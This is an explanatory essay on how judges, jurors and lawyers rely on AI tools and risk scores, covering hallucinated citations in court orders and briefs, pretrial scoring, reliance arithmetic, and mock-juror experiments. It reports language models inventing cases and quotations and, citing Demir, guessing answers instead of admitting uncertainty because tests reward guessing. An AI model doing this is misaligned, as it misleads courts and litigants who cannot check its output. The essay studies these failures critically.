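# AI systems as sources of information in court: how judges and jurors rely on them and how their reliability is tested

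## How information from AI systems reaches a court

Judges, jurors and lawyers now get some of their information from AI systems. A judge may ask a chatbot for the leading cases on a point of law. A bail hearing may start with a program's estimate of how likely the defendant is to return to court. A party may file a brief that a program wrote, or offer a program's analysis of a DNA sample as evidence. Judges and jurors often have no practical way to redo this work, so they partly rely on the system when they decide.

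Most of the information from AI systems that reaches a court comes from large language models or risk scores. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and drafts documents in ordinary language; ChatGPT is the best-known example. A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, which a judge receives as advice. In *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most scores in use rest on older statistical methods and would hardly count as AI today. But researchers know more about these scores than about newer tools, because outcomes such as a missed hearing are comparatively easy to observe.

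### Help for the judge

Federal judges in the United States use language models to draft jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up. According to interviews described in Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, some judges also use models to summarise documents, or to draft the opinion after deciding the case themselves. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 60% of 112 federal judges reported using at least one AI tool.

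When a judge or a member of the judge's staff uses an AI system, usually nobody outside the judge's office sees the output. The parties see the finished order but not the exchange that produced it, so only the judge's office can check the output before the ruling. New York is a partial exception, because its courts keep the prompts of judges and staff as records open to audit. After the ruling, the parties can check the order for errors, but they need an appeal or a motion to undo it.

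Two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, have admitted that their staff drafted faulty orders with generative AI. The orders misquoted state law, named people who had no part in the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Neals has since barred clerks and interns from drafting opinions or orders with AI. Wingate now wants a second, independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of every case it cites. The printed copies are a crude check that the cases exist.

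On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated Judge Wingate's preliminary injunction against a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. It also ordered the case reassigned to another judge, as Robinson (2026) reported in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*. Wingate's orders had cited fabricated parties, fabricated quotations and a nonexistent case.

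### Why language models invent cases

Developers train a language model by adjusting its numerical weights until it predicts well which word comes next in a very large body of text. The model then answers a question by producing a likely continuation piece by piece. Legal citations have a rigid form (two names, a volume, a page, a year), so a model can easily produce one even if no court ever decided such a case. False content that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

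Language models often give an answer when they don't know the right one. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, takes up Kalai and colleagues' explanation that most tests of language models count right answers, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits it is unsure. Demir tested for this behaviour with 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each of which cites a case. The model has to pick that case's holding (the point of law it decided) from five candidates. In 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". Six language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Demir ran mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the best research products perform, but they show how strongly models can tend to answer rather than abstain.

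Legal research companies try to counter this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model first fetches documents from a collection, such as a database of judgments, and then answers from them. Outright invention becomes rarer, but according to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), these systems tend instead to misuse real documents, by relying on a version of a statute that no longer applies or on a passage cut off from the part that qualifies it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, explains that the retrieved passages may be on the right topic but lack the fact that matters, or may contradict one another. When a system searches several times in a row, a false statement from an early round can also steer the later ones.

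An error can start in the search, in the writing, or in the way the two combine. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) paired two search methods with four language models and tested the combinations on questions about European data protection law and a French-language civil code. When GPT-5 answered the data protection questions, switching from searching by shared words to searching by meaning raised the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim from 20% to 36%. When a small Llama model answered the civil code questions, the same switch lowered the share from 46% to 32%. These models are no longer current, but the result suggests that it is hard to certify a search engine or a language model on its own.

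### Official advice about a defendant

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In dozens of American jurisdictions, the judge can consult a Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Staff look up nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record, and software uses a public formula to turn them into points for three outcomes: missing court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence.

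Take a 21-year-old arrested for a non-violent offence, with another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date in the past two years. The scoring sheet, APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), comes from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool. It yields these points:

| Recorded fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
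|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| What the judge sees | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no violence flag |

At 23, the same person with the same record would get a 4 for new arrest instead of a 5. Researchers set the points by estimating from past cases how strongly each fact was associated with each outcome, then rounding the results, partly to make scoring easier, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019).

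APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness* explains that the report goes to the judge and, in most places, to the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. The judge is free to disregard the report. A defence lawyer who receives it can object if it lists someone else's conviction and can redo the arithmetic by hand, but nobody in the courtroom can check the forecast.

A score also goes wrong in different ways from a language model. It cannot invent a precedent, because it outputs only a few numbers and a flag, but it leaves out information that a judge can see. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the score's prediction as f(X), where X is the set of recorded facts, and the judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε). U is what the judge can see but the record lacks, such as remorse, and ε is noise, such as fatigue or the effect of a defendant's demeanour. The score omits U but is also unaffected by ε. Its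 errors are visible only across many cases. A single invented case proves that a language model erred, but a single missed hearing by a low-scoring defendant does not prove the score wrong, since some low scorers will always miss court. Testing the score requires a large group, to see whether low scorers miss court less often than high scorers.

If a risk score is too high and the judge follows it, a person who would have returned to court stays in jail. APPR's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2025* summarises a study by DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque that compared people who spent more than seven days in jail before trial with people who spent a day or less. The longer stay raised the odds of a missed court date or an arrest by roughly 50%, and the odds of a conviction by 36%. This estimate comes from records, so it depends on how well the researchers made the two groups comparable. In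 one New Mexico court, people whom judges detained at the prosecution's request spent four months in jail on average, and 43% of them had their cases dismissed. A dismissal doesn't show that the judge misjudged the risk, but the person has still spent that time in jail. If a score is too low and the judge follows it, the person released may commit a new offence and harm someone.

### What the parties bring

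Parties bring AI output into court as argument, in the text of their filings, and as proof. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which AI-generated text, as flagged by detection software, rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026, though such software makes mistakes. As proof, a party may offer a program's match between two faces or its reading of a mixed DNA sample. Computer output offered as proof is called machine-generated evidence. Rule 707, a proposed federal rule of evidence, would set conditions for admitting it.

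The judge and the other side both receive this material, and the other side has a strong incentive to challenge it. This traditional safeguard works badly when the other side has no lawyer. Williams observes that people who represent themselves are the least able to verify what an AI tool gives them. They also sign their filings under many of the same duties as attorneys. Jurors depend almost completely on the lawyers, because judges instruct them not to look things up.

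Errors in a party's AI-drafted text can end up in a judge's order, as happened in the Georgia murder case of Hannah Payne. Payne, who is serving life in prison plus 13 years, asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, a prosecutor, used AI software to draft the state's briefs and a proposed order, a text that a party prepares for the judge to sign. She did not verify the citations. The trial judge adopted much of the text, and the order denying Payne's request contained nine citations to cases that do not exist or do not support the point, according to the Georgia Supreme Court's *Payne v. State* (2026). The justices vacated the order and sent the case back, and they suspended Leslie from practising before their court for six months, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026). They also urged trial judges to read proposed orders with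 the possibility in mind that AI was used to prepare them, Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) reported.

There have been other cases like Payne's. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court dealt with AI-invented material. The people who used the AI include lawyers, litigants without lawyers, prosecutors, judges and an arbitrator. A Québec court annulled the arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that do not exist.

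### Relying on a source, and being right to

The Georgia judge relied on an unreliable text. Reliance is acting on a source's answer. Reliability is how often a source's answers are correct on a stated kind of question under stated conditions. Trust is an attitude towards the source, and a person can distrust a tool and still rely on its answer, for example because a hearing is about to start.

How much a judge relies on a research tool may not match how reliable the tool is. For example, a judge might ask two tools 100 questions each and copy every answer from the first into an order, though it gets only 70 right. The same judge might ignore the second tool, which gets 98 right, because of a dislike for its maker.

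The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a source's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Williams points out that measuring this takes two rates: how often a person accepts correct output and how often they reject incorrect output. The judge in the example accepts all 70 of the first tool's correct answers but catches none of its 30 errors. The judge rejects everything from the second tool, which catches both errors but also discards 98 correct answers. A single figure for how much judges use AI, or for how accurate the AI is, would not show either rate.

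### Which answers anyone can check

Both measurements require ground truth, the correct answer against which researchers score an output. In court, that answer may be available immediately, months later, or never, depending on the question.

A person can check some answers by looking them up. The easiest thing to check is whether a cited case exists, which takes a minute with a database search. Checking whether the case supports the argument takes longer, because somebody has to read it, and errors of this kind are common. Demir cites a public tracker that had counted 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, more than half of which (1,264) dated from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, someone had cited a real authority for a point that it does not support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that even a real citation is of little use until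 one knows that it fits the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings.

Williams separates errors of commission, such as a made-up case or a misquoted statute, from errors of omission, such as a controlling decision that the tool left out. A reader can find errors of commission by checking what the tool wrote, but can find omissions only by doing the research again, which is the work the tool was meant to save. A judge who checks every citation in an AI-written memo may therefore still decide the case without knowing about a controlling precedent.

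Other answers become known only later. When a judge decides whether to release a defendant, no one yet knows whether the defendant will come back to court. For some defendants no one ever will, because a person in jail has no chance to skip a hearing or to return for one. APPR reports that the PSA's developers gathered 1.5 million cases but could use only about half of them, because in the others the defendant had been in detention or the data were incomplete. The recorded outcomes are also only proxies for what the defendant did. Under the PSA's definitions, a "failure to appear" means that someone missed a hearing and the court issued a warrant or something similar, and an arrest counts as a "new arrest" whether or not the person committed an offense.

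Some legal questions have no agreed answer, such as what sentence a burglar deserves or how much a lost hand is worth. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left legal correctness and the size of damages awards out of their review partly because both are so hard to measure. *Judge AI* (2026) shows the difficulty. It gave a language model the same materials that human judges had received in earlier experiments by Spamann and Klöhn, and asked it to decide the same cases. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges did, and its strictness closely matched that of a group of law students. This could mean that the model outperforms judges, or that it lacks the judgment for which judges are appointed. Deciding whether the model or the judges erred would require settling how far a judge should depart from the letter of the law, which legal scholars have debated for centuries.

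## When a decision-maker is justified in relying on a source they cannot check

### How accurate a person and a tool are together

Suppose a law clerk asks a research tool legal questions, accepts the answers that look right and redoes the research for the rest. How often the clerk ends up with the correct answer depends on four numbers: the tool's accuracy (p), the clerk's accuracy when working alone (h), the share of the tool's correct answers that the clerk accepts (a), and the share of its wrong answers that the clerk catches (c). The last two make up appropriate reliance.

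The clerk can get a question right by accepting a correct answer, which happens in a share p·a of cases. The clerk can also reject the tool's answer and then find the right one alone. The rejected answers include some correct ones, p(1 − a), and some wrong ones, (1 − p)c. If the clerk gets a share h of all these redone questions right, the accuracy of the pair is:

p·a + h·[p(1 − a) + (1 − p)c]

Suppose a tool answers 2,000 questions and is right 83% of the time, giving 1,660 correct answers and 340 wrong ones. A clerk who is right 70% of the time alone accepts 95% of the tool's correct answers.

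| | Clerk catches 40% of wrong answers | Clerk catches none |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 1,577 | 1,577 |
| Correct answers needlessly redone | 83 | 83 |
| Wrong answers caught and redone | 136 | 0 |
| Redone questions the clerk gets right | 153 | 58 |
| Correct in the end | 1,730 (86.5%) | 1,635 (81.8%) |

The clerk who catches 40% of the errors does better with the tool than either would do alone. The clerk who catches none does worse than the tool, because redoing good answers spoils some of them. The pair beats the tool when the errors that the clerk repairs outnumber the correct answers that the clerk spoils:

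h(1 − p)c > p(1 − a)(1 − h)

In this example, the clerk has to catch at least 10.5% of the errors. This condition gets harder to meet as tools improve. If the tool were right 98% of the time, the same clerk would lower the overall accuracy even if they caught every error, because they would repair 1.4% of the answers and spoil about 1.5%. General advice to be sceptical of AI is therefore bad for some combinations of person and tool.

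The formula assumes that the clerk is as accurate on the redone questions as on any others. This probably overstates the clerk's accuracy, because questions the tool gets wrong may be hard for people too. If the clerk corrected only 40% of the caught errors, the pair's accuracy would fall from 86.5% to about 84.5%.

A 2024 synthesis of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), found that combinations of people and AI did not, on average, outperform whichever was better alone, though results varied by task. But in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers who used an AI assistant to check requests for default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who never responded to the lawsuit, generally did better than either the assistant alone or reviewers without it. They also caught most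 of the assistant's mistakes. It probably helped that the task consists of separate requirements that a reviewer can check one by one.

Having the tool explain its answers in order to raise c can instead lower it and raise a. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) cites several experiments in which explanations made people accept more of the advice, right or wrong, without making them better at telling the two apart. To measure a and c, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only the cases in which a person first disagreed with the AI, because someone who already had the same answer did not need to rely on it.

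### Errors that reading does not reveal

The share of errors a person catches depends on the kind of error, because checking a draft can reveal mistakes in what it says but not what it leaves out. If half of the tool's 340 errors are omissions, a clerk who catches 80% of the other errors and none of the omissions catches 40% overall. More careful reading could raise that to at most 50%.

Omissions can decide cases. Williams reports that a New York judge named "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem in AI-generated filings. For example, a filing may ignore controlling decisions of the Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeals court, even if every case it cites is real and correctly quoted.

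Lawyers have measured omissions when using software to pick out the relevant documents from a large collection. They could estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found because the collection was fixed. Williams points out that a legal memo is not drawn from a fixed collection, so this method does not work for memos.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that AI often has negligible net value for lawyers, because any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to check. Language models cannot tell whether a statement is true, and users often cannot see how the models produced it. Lawyers must vouch for the accuracy of everything they produce, so they have to check all of it. Yuvaraj calls the argument a hypothesis in a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to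 using AI* (2025).

Suppose a research memo takes five hours by hand. A tool drafts one in minutes, citing 20 cases, and the lawyer needs 12 minutes to read each case. Checking the citations then takes four hours, so the tool saves about one hour. Looking for omitted cases could easily use up that hour.

A reply in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that Yuvaraj has no measurements of how long checking takes. It also points out that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from a blank page. A commenter on the article answers that confirming an invented case does not exist can take a long time, and that the checker must also worry about what the tool left out.

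The objection about existing habits is a good one, because only the extra checking counts against AI. A lawyer researching by hand would have read most of those 20 cases anyway. Yuvaraj's argument is strongest where checking means repeating the work, as when a lawyer looks for omissions. It is weakest where checking is much quicker than doing the work, as when a lawyer compares a chronology with dated letters.

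Checking a source may be worthwhile for the court but not for the person who has to do it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a world in which automating a task keeps getting cheaper while expert checking gets more expensive, so people increasingly use output that nobody has verified. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) counts law among the fields where checking persists, because sanctions make skipping the check worse for people than doing it. More than 2,000 court matters have involved AI hallucinations, which suggests that sanctions do not always deter people from skipping the check. The deterrent is also weaker for judges, who risk reversal and embarrassment but not a malpractice suit. As tools improve, each check becomes less likely to find an error, which makes skipping it more tempting.

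According to Williams, a lawyer who cannot fully check an AI tool's output can decline the task, do it without AI, use the tool only for the parts that are easy to check, or check what is feasible and accept the remaining risk. The last option means relying on some of the output without checking it.

### What a novice can go by

Philosophers have long asked when people are justified in taking someone else's word, which they call the problem of testimony. Goldman (2001) describes two earlier answers in *Experts*. John Hardwig held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Tyler Burge held that people may accept what others present as true unless they have stronger reasons not to.

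Goldman replies that what a listener knows about the speaker can make a great difference. For example, if you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic, it seems reasonable to believe them until you open your eyes and see that they are wearing a blindfold. Burge's default rule also doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, since the listener cannot believe both. A juror who hears two DNA analysts disagree is in this position, and has no opinion of their own about DNA analysis to help them choose.

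Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that such a novice might use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- ratings by people who can assess expertise, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records.

Novices have trouble judging experts by their arguments because many of the premises are esoteric, meaning that a novice has no way of knowing whether they are true. A novice can still notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, and infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor indicator of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also give them.

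Biases are often easier to discover. For example, a reader who knows nothing about cancer can find out who paid for a published report on a new cancer drug. Goldman cites a study of such reports in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has for deciding whether to trust that expert. Assessing the record requires knowing which of the expert's past answers were right, and a novice can sometimes know this because a claim that only experts can evaluate at first may later be easy for anyone to check. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in the next century, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things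 must have some knowledge that others lack. Goldman concedes that this is little use to jurors, who have no opportunity to research the witnesses' records.

### How much a report should change a belief

Probability theory shows how much a source's answer should change a listener's confidence in a claim, given how reliable the source is. Suppose a source says yes to 90% of true claims and to 10% of false ones. A yes is then nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is nine. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, multiplies the odds by this ratio. A judge who thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false starts with odds of 1 to 1, and a yes raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the judge had given the claim only a 10% chance, the same yes would raise it to 50%.

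If a second source answers yes as well, the judge multiplies again. Writing X and Y for a yes from each source, and H for the claim:

odds after both = prior odds × P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)

If the second source is as accurate as the first and independent of it, so that neither one's errors make the other's more likely, the last ratio is also 9. The odds then rise from 9:1 to 81:1, which is a probability of about 98.8%. If the second source copies the first, its answer will also be yes whether or not the claim is true, so the last ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 90%.

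Goldman uses this reasoning to show that a guru with a thousand blind followers is no more credible than a guru with none. A follower's agreement adds nothing even if they repeat the guru's opinion only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as they do so equally often whether the guru is right or wrong. Many real sources fall between blind copying and full independence. Agreement from a source that copies half the time and otherwise judges independently would raise the judge's confidence from 90% to about 94%.

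In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes the general principle and argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The proof does assume that the first source's reliability is known. When it is unknown, a follower's careful choice of that source may be some evidence that the source is reliable. A program that automatically repeats another program's output doesn't provide this evidence, because it hasn't chosen its source.

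*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann 2002) models a listener who does not know how reliable a source is. The source either always reports the truth or answers at random, and the listener revises their beliefs about the claim and the source together. Suppose the claim is as likely true as false, the source has a 50% chance of being reliable, and a random source says yes half the time. One yes raises the probability of the claim to 75%. A second yes raises it to 83% if it comes from the same source, or to 90% if it comes from a separate one.

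Asking the same source twice helps in this model because a random source would often change its answer. Bovens and Hartmann found cases in which it helps more than asking two sources. In these cases, the source is probably random, but a random source would rarely say yes, so two yeses in a row are good evidence that the source is reliable.

A language model that has learned a mistaken rule of law may give the same wrong answer every time. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that the advantage of varied sources returns if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of random. Language models' errors seem closer to systematic bias, so a judge should be wary of treating a repeated answer as confirmation.

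Revising both beliefs at once can also lead a judge to trust a reliable source less after it gives a correct answer. Suppose a judge gives a true claim about the law only a 10% chance of being true, and a reliable source a 50% chance of being reliable. If the source says the claim is true, Bovens and Hartmann's model raises the claim's probability to 25% but lowers the probability that the source is reliable to about 17%. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, ran simulations of this model and a rival one. They argue that neither solves the bootstrapping problem, which is roughly how to learn whether a source is reliable from little more than its own reports. A judge who cannot check a tool's answers therefore needs outside evidence about the tool.

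### Which signs still work when the source is a machine

Goldman was writing about human experts, and not all of the signs carry over to AI systems. The arguments a source gives carry over least well. A person who doesn't know the answer may hesitate or contradict themselves under questioning. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI systems lack these markers of failure, since they show no hesitation or self-doubt and their reasoning is often inaccessible.

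Some language models display intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that seeing these steps leads people to regard the system as human-like and intellectually superior, and so to defer to it. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 Reddit accounts by people who had used AI for legal problems. Most did not mention checking the advice, and the study concludes that people acted on it because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. Some may have checked without saying so, but a lawyerly style is a poor guide to whether advice is correct, because language models can produce it for right and wrong answers alike.

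Only the parts of an argument that an outsider can verify, such as whether a cited case exists, remain useful to a decision-maker who cannot check the source. A source could also help by indicating when it is likely to be wrong. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) makes this a condition for trusting a system and argues that reliable output is not enough if users cannot tell where it stops being reliable.

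Agreement between AI systems is weaker evidence than it looks, because two legal products may run on the same model, and different models may have learned from the same mistaken web page. This limits the check used by a minority of the Reddit users, who compared the answers of several language models. People can allow for shared origins if they know about them. In experiments reported in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020), participants lowered their estimates of the sources' reliability when they learned that the sources shared a background, such as having attended the same bad school. But a juror who hears that two programs agree may never learn that they share a component.

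A court can infer less from a program's credentials than from a person's. A law degree is evidence of a broad set of skills, because people who can pass the exams can usually do related work. Williams notes that approval of an AI tool by the technology office of New York's courts means that the tool is technically safe to use, not that it is suitable for any particular task.

Interests are still a useful sign of reliability, but the interests that matter are now those of the people behind the tool. Lange points out that an AI system feels no social or economic pressure, which might make it less biased than a paid expert. But its maker wants to sell it. Williams quotes participants in a New York hearing who warned courts not to take vendors' claims "at face value". The drug studies suggest that courts should be just as cautious about accuracy tests that a vendor paid for.

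Track records carry over best to machines, and in one respect they work better for them, because researchers can put 5,000 questions to a program and count the correct answers, which nobody can do with an expert witness. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the program understands anything. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) holds that a system can give justified answers without understanding as long as it reliably tracks the truth, and makes demonstrable competence one of the grounds for trusting it.

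A good record on one task may be weak evidence of reliability on another. Williams describes a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then has it draft arguments from many long ones. The lawyer may not notice that the task has changed, or that the developer has since updated the model. A tool cannot build a track record on questions with no agreed answer, such as the proper sentence for a burglary.

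### How far to defer

Some philosophers hold that if a tool has a better record than the judge on the exact question at hand, the judge should simply adopt its answer. This view is known as preemptionism. The main argument for it is that anyone who mixes in their own less reliable opinion will be right less often, as happened with the clerk who had the 98% accurate tool.

Lange objects that even a very accurate system may lack information that the user has, and that a user who stops reasoning can no longer notice when the system fails. Lange proposes instead that the user strongly defer by default but reconsider when the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when the user has a relevant reason that the system plausibly did not take into account.

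Judges will mostly invoke the last of these, because it does not require them to know anything about the tool's testing. If a risk score counts a missed court date against a defendant who was in hospital that day, a judge who knows about the hospital stay has information the score leaves out and good grounds to depart from it. But a judge who finds a defendant's manner evasive may feel just as well informed, even though that impression may come only from the judge's own tiredness. Lange's rule permits a departure in both cases if the judge's reason is plausible enough. Such departures help only if they correct more errors than they introduce, which a judge cannot tell from any single case.

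## Experiments with mock jurors, lay participants and legal professionals

Researchers can test how a tool's advice affects decisions by giving many people the same case and changing only the advice or its apparent source. If they assign people to the versions at random and the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the change caused the difference. Most of these experiments use members of the public, who are easier to recruit than judges and who decide some real cases as jurors.

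### A robot that proposes a sentence

In Japan, members of the public sit beside professional judges in serious criminal trials and help choose the sentence. They can look at graphs of the sentences in similar past cases. An AI system could find such cases and suggest a sentence. In *Can AI Become Reliable Source to Support Human Decision Making in a Court Scene?*, Hayashi and Wakabayashi (2017) tested how people would respond to such a system. Participants acting as jurors read about a case and similar ones, saw sentences proposed by an expert robot and a human, and then chose a sentence themselves.

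Participants tended to agree with adequate material whether it came from the robot or a human expert. Hayashi and Wakabayashi concluded that intelligent systems "can be a reliable source of information" in court.

The participants' agreement with the robot's proposed sentences shows that they relied on it, but not that it was reliable, if "reliable" means usually right. Testing this would have required comparing its proposals with the correct sentences, and for most crimes there is no agreement on what the correct sentence is. People might agree just as often with a robot that picked at random from the range of plausible-sounding sentences, even though it would be useless as a guide.

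The condition "when it is adequate" may indicate appropriate reliance, but researchers could establish that only with a standard of adequacy that doesn't depend on what the participants accept.

In a later study, *Influence of Robophobia on Decision Making in a Court Scenario* (2018), Hayashi and Wakabayashi examined people's dislike of robots. A 2019 study with two colleagues compared a physical robot with a computer-generated one. In *Experimental Investigation on the Influence of Prior Knowledge of a Decision-support Robot* (2020), some participants first heard a lecture on case-based reasoning, the method such a system uses to work out a suggestion from similar past cases. The lecture made no statistically significant difference to the sentences they chose, although some of the people who heard it conformed more. This is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that explaining how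 a tool works makes jurors more critical of it. *How Sequential Suggestions from a Robot and Human Jury Influence Decision Making* (2023) tested a setting closer to a jury room, in which a robot and human jurors made suggestions one after the other.

### When the judge and the AI disagree

In one of Hayashi's experiments, about a robbery and killing, people deferred to both AI and human experts, but more to the humans when they wanted a heavier sentence. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) describe this result and ask what jurors do when a judge and an AI system contradict each other. They ran two online experiments in Japan, with 1,735 and 1,731 people, and registered their hypothesis and analysis in advance.

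In a study by Watamura and colleagues, participants read about a murder and imagined themselves as jurors. They learned that an experienced judge and an AI system trained on extensive case law had received the same information. For half of the participants, the judge recommended prison and the AI a suspended sentence, and for the other half the recommendations were reversed. Participants then gave their own answer on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). Some read a version with mitigating circumstances, such as a wife killing a husband who had regularly beaten her. The researchers expected people to side with the judge in these versions, because AI supposedly lacks a feel for mitigating circumstances.

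Swapping the recommendations made no detectable difference in either experiment. Mitigating circumstances lowered the average answer substantially, from 5.20 to 3.43 in the first experiment and from 5.98 to 3.64 in the second.

Watamura and colleagues suggest that jurors may treat AI opinions as equal to a judge's. But jurors who ignored both opinions would have produced the same result. To see why, write J = 1 if the judge recommends prison and J = −1 if the judge recommends a suspended sentence. The AI always recommends the opposite, −J. If a participant gives the judge's opinion a weight of w and the AI's a weight of v, then:

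answer = own view + wJ − vJ = own view + (w − v)J

Swapping the recommendations changes the answer by 2(w − v). If the change is zero, the weights w and v are equal, but they could both be large or both be zero. Distinguishing these cases would require a group that received no advice or only one opinion, and neither experiment included such a group.

Many participants were also inattentive. More than half got at least one of three simple questions about the story wrong, and the main analyses kept only 787 people in the first experiment and 860 in the second. Jurors who have sat through a trial would probably remember basic facts such as how the victim died.

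Other experiments measure whether people consider a procedure fair, rather than whether they would rely on it. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants evaluated decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had looked at an algorithm's recommendation. They considered the algorithm's decisions less fair than the human's. Adding a human reviewer closed this gap overall, though only partly among Black liberals. It did so even when the reviewer hardly scrutinised the recommendation. Chen and colleagues warn that token oversight could therefore make a flawed system look legitimate.

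### How often people change a forecast

A forecast that someone will commit another crime can be checked against police records, unlike a judge's choice of sentence. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) trained their own program on records from Broward County, Florida, where judges see scores from a commercial program called COMPAS. Their program's predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend within two years were right 68% of the time, which is close to COMPAS's accuracy.

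In the main study, 103 people, most of whom had served on a jury, read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend. They then saw the program's forecast, along with its 68% accuracy rate, and could change their answer.

Participants changed 390 of 5,150 answers, or 7.6%. This rate understates how willing they were to follow the program, because in 3,692 cases they already agreed with it and had no reason to change. The program contradicted them 1,458 times, and they switched to its answer 340 times, or 23%. In the other 50 changes, they dropped an answer that the program had supported.

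With advice, participants' accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. Each question had only two possible answers, so every changed answer either corrected a mistake or created one. The rise of 1.4 percentage points implies about 230 corrections and 160 new mistakes. Participants would have been right 68% of the time if they had always copied the program, so on this task they would have done better to drop their own opinion, as preemptionists recommend.

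Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that people followed the program more readily when it predicted no new crime. Participants changed 260 answers in that direction and 130 in the other. But the program also contradicted them much more often in that direction, and the published counts point the other way once one looks only at disagreements. They fix the number of people who switched only to within a range:

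| Program's forecast, compared with the person's first answer | Disagreements | Person switched to the program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 1,149 | 210 to 260 (18–23%) |
| Harsher | 309 | 80 to 130 (26–42%) |

When people disagreed with the program, they were more willing to accept a harsher forecast than a more lenient one. The defendants in the two rows differ, so the harshness of the forecast may not be the cause. Still, choosing a different denominator reverses the apparent finding.

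The researchers then tried to make people more responsive to the advice. Telling participants after every case whether the defendant had reoffended had no noticeable effect, even when the program was mostly right in the early cases. Paying them for correct answers had no noticeable effect either. Each of these conditions had only 20 people, so the studies could have missed modest effects.

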